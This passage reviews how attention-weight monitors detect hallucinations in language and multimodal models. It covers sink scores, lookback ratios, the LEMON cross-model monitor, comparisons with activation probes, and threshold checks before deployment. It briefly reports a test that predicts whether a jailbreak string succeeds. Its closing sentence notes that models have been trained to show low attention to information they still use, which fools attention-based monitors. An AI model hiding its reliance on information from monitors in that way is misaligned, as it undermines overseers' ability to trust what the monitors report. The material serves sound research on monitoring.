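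The paper also relates earlier detectors to sink scores. One uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention weights, and each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus that token's attention to itself. Another adds up the logarithms of every token's attention to itself, which fall when attention shifts to sinks.

No such formula links sinks to the lookback ratio, and they are connected only because a head's weights add up to 1. In the example with a ratio of 0.46, suppose the head moves 0.2 of its weight from the document to the start token. The document's share drops from 0.30 to 0.10, but the ratio stays at 0.46 because the document and the start token are both in the prompt. If the 0.2 goes to a comma in the answer instead, the ratio drops to 0.12. The model then seems to be relying on its own words, but the comma may just be a sink.

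The lookback ratios also predicted errors, with ROC-AUCs of 0.81–0.87, on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered from memory. The models were given no document for these questions, so ignoring a document can't explain the results.

These results don't show that sinks cause hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues describe the scores as a correlational signal and leave interventions to future work. A sink score also includes attention from later positions in the prompt, which doesn't depend on the answer, so when the answer is short, the classifier may mostly be recognising difficult questions.

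In image-reading models, position can mislead a detector. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, and many researchers assume that the models attend less to the image when this happens. *HaloProbe* (2026) tested this assumption with LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 5,000 pictures. Among objects mentioned at the same position in the description, invented ones often had as much image attention as real ones, or more. Repeated mentions of the same object also distorted the comparison, and accounting for them removed most of the apparent gap.

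Averaging over whole descriptions can reverse the pattern. Suppose that early in the descriptions, 90 real objects have an average image share of 0.30 and 10 invented ones have 0.32. Later on, 20 real objects have an average of 0.10 and 40 invented ones have 0.12. The invented objects have the higher share at both stages, but because most of them come late, their overall average is 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the real objects. A detector could use this difference to predict errors, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that invented objects get less image attention than real ones at the same stage.

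Length and position don't explain every signal of this kind. *Don't Blink* (2026) tested whether attention to an image during written reasoning predicts anything beyond what output length predicts. When the classifier included length, the attention measure kept its positive coefficient in 148 of 180 data splits, and it mattered more than length in 10 of 18 tests on new data.

### Monitoring a model without labelled examples

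A detector with one coefficient per head must be retrained for each new model, because heads at the same position in two models can have different functions. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models described a restaurant from a data record and wrongly wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of the 1,024 pairs of heads at the same positions had a correlation of only 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that both models produced, the average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19.

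The models may still attend in the same way, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Rearranging the heads, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, does not change the layer's output.

LEMON is a neural network that takes in the attention weights from all heads and layers, along with the probability the monitored model gave each token it wrote. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change LEMON's score. To save computation, LEMON combines the prompt tokens into one unit, groups the generated tokens in runs of eight, and drops attention weights below 0.1. It updates its score as the text appears, so it can stop an answer partway through.

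The researchers trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The task was to find hallucinations in summaries, answers based on retrieved passages, and descriptions of businesses:

| Monitor | Average ROC-AUC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| LEMON, better of two versions | 0.694 |
| The same version without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| Network trained on token probabilities alone | 0.645 |
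| Token probabilities, no training | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 0.514 |

LEMON beats untrained token probabilities by about 0.10, but only about half of this gain comes from attention. A network trained on the probabilities alone already reaches 0.645.

The largest reported gain comes from a test on ten more models and two datasets of general-knowledge questions. LEMON's average ROC-AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities used without training. The test didn't include the network trained on probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from attention.

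LEMON's advantage over the lookback ratios also shrinks quickly once labels are available. With ten labelled examples from the new model, a classifier built on LEMON's features did 2.2 points better than one built on lookback ratios. With more examples, the two did about equally well.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would get the model to help with a harmful request. LEMON had an average ROC-AUC of 0.650. A simple measure, the average attention from the last prompt token to the instruction tokens, scored 0.585 but did better than both versions of LEMON on one of the six models. Every attack used the same added string of characters, so the results give little evidence about other kinds of jailbreak.

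In another experiment, LEMON stopped an answer when a hallucination seemed likely. For Llama-2-13B's answers to questions about retrieved passages, one setting kept 90% of the text and reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43%, but it also cut off 27% of the answers.

Monitoring added 6–8% to the time Llama-2-13B needed per token, including the slowdown from switching to an implementation that exposes the attention weights. The measurement used a single example, so it is worth repeating for much longer prompts.

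### Attention monitors and activation probes

An activation probe uses the vectors in the residual stream instead of attention weights. In the tool-selection study, a probe clearly beat attention on synthetic tasks but not consistently on the public benchmark. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a version of the lookback ratios that treats the system prompt, the question and the text so far as separate groups. They used four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets of factual questions.

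The probe's average F1 score was 0.01–0.02 higher in three of the models and practically the same in the fourth. Mi and colleagues also used one model to compare the methods on unseen datasets, training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The lookback ratios did slightly better on three of the four. The largest difference was on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at 0.60 compared with 0.56. In the LEMON experiments, neither method did noticeably better than guessing on unseen models.

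These differences are too small to settle the choice in general. A deployer with labelled data can train both and compare them. Unlike the probe's score, attention weights at least suggest a passage for the reviewer to read first.

### What to check before deployment

A high ROC-AUC doesn't tell a deployer how many false alarms to expect, because it describes how a detector ranks outputs, not what happens at a particular threshold. Waldendorf and colleagues trained their detectors on parliamentary speeches and also tested them on noisy telephone conversations. The table shows the results for the audio ratio:

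| Model and recordings | Hallucination rate | Flagged | Alarms that were right | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B, parliament | about 3% | 3.0% | 68% | 61% |
| Voxtral-3B, telephone | 15.8% | 29.1% | 40% | 74% |
| Qwen-2-Audio, parliament | about 3% | 3.6% | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen-2-Audio, telephone | 20.6% | 67.0% | 29% | 95% |

With other sets of attention features, the Qwen-2-Audio detector flagged up to 79% of the telephone recordings. The researchers mainly blame the threshold, because the PR-AUC hardly changed (0.56 for parliament and 0.60 for telephone). But hallucinations were about six times as common in the telephone recordings, which should have raised the PR-AUC considerably. So the detector's ranking must also have become worse, and a new threshold would fix only part of the problem.

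A deployer should therefore label a sample of outputs from actual use, set the threshold on one part, and count the false alarms on the rest. The deployer can also use this sample to test whether the monitor beats simpler signals. On Qwen-2-Audio's telephone transcripts, perplexity, which measures how improbable the output was under the model, had a PR-AUC of 0.69 without using attention weights.

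The sample should include errors that the model makes confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested hallucination detectors on questions where a strong association, such as two names that often appear together, can lead to a wrong answer. Models were more confident in their answers when the association was stronger, and most of the detectors did barely better than guessing when it was strongest. A detector's average score over all errors could hide this weakness.

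A monitor must be tested again for each new model or task, and it usually needs new training data. Even a monitor like LEMON, which can work without labels from the new model, needs some labelled outputs to measure how often its alarms are right. Using fewer heads may help a detector work under new conditions. For Voxtral-3B, a detector with 99 features had a slightly lower PR-AUC than one with 300 on parliamentary speeches (0.66 compared with 0.68), but a higher one on telephone calls (0.64 compared with 0.61).

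The deployer also needs access to the attention weights. This rules out models available only through a company's interface, unless the company runs the monitor itself. Some recent models have no attention weights in most of their layers, so a detector designed for an older model may have far fewer weights to use when applied to them.

An alarm means that outputs with similar scores were wrong at a certain rate in tests, and the message should include that rate. For Voxtral-3B on telephone calls, the stated rate would be about four correct alarms in ten. The reviewer should then compare the output with its source, including the text around the flagged words. To conclude that the model ignored a document, someone would have to remove or mask the document and see whether the answer changes. A low share can't prove that the model didn't use a piece of information, because researchers have trained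 models to show low attention to information they still use.
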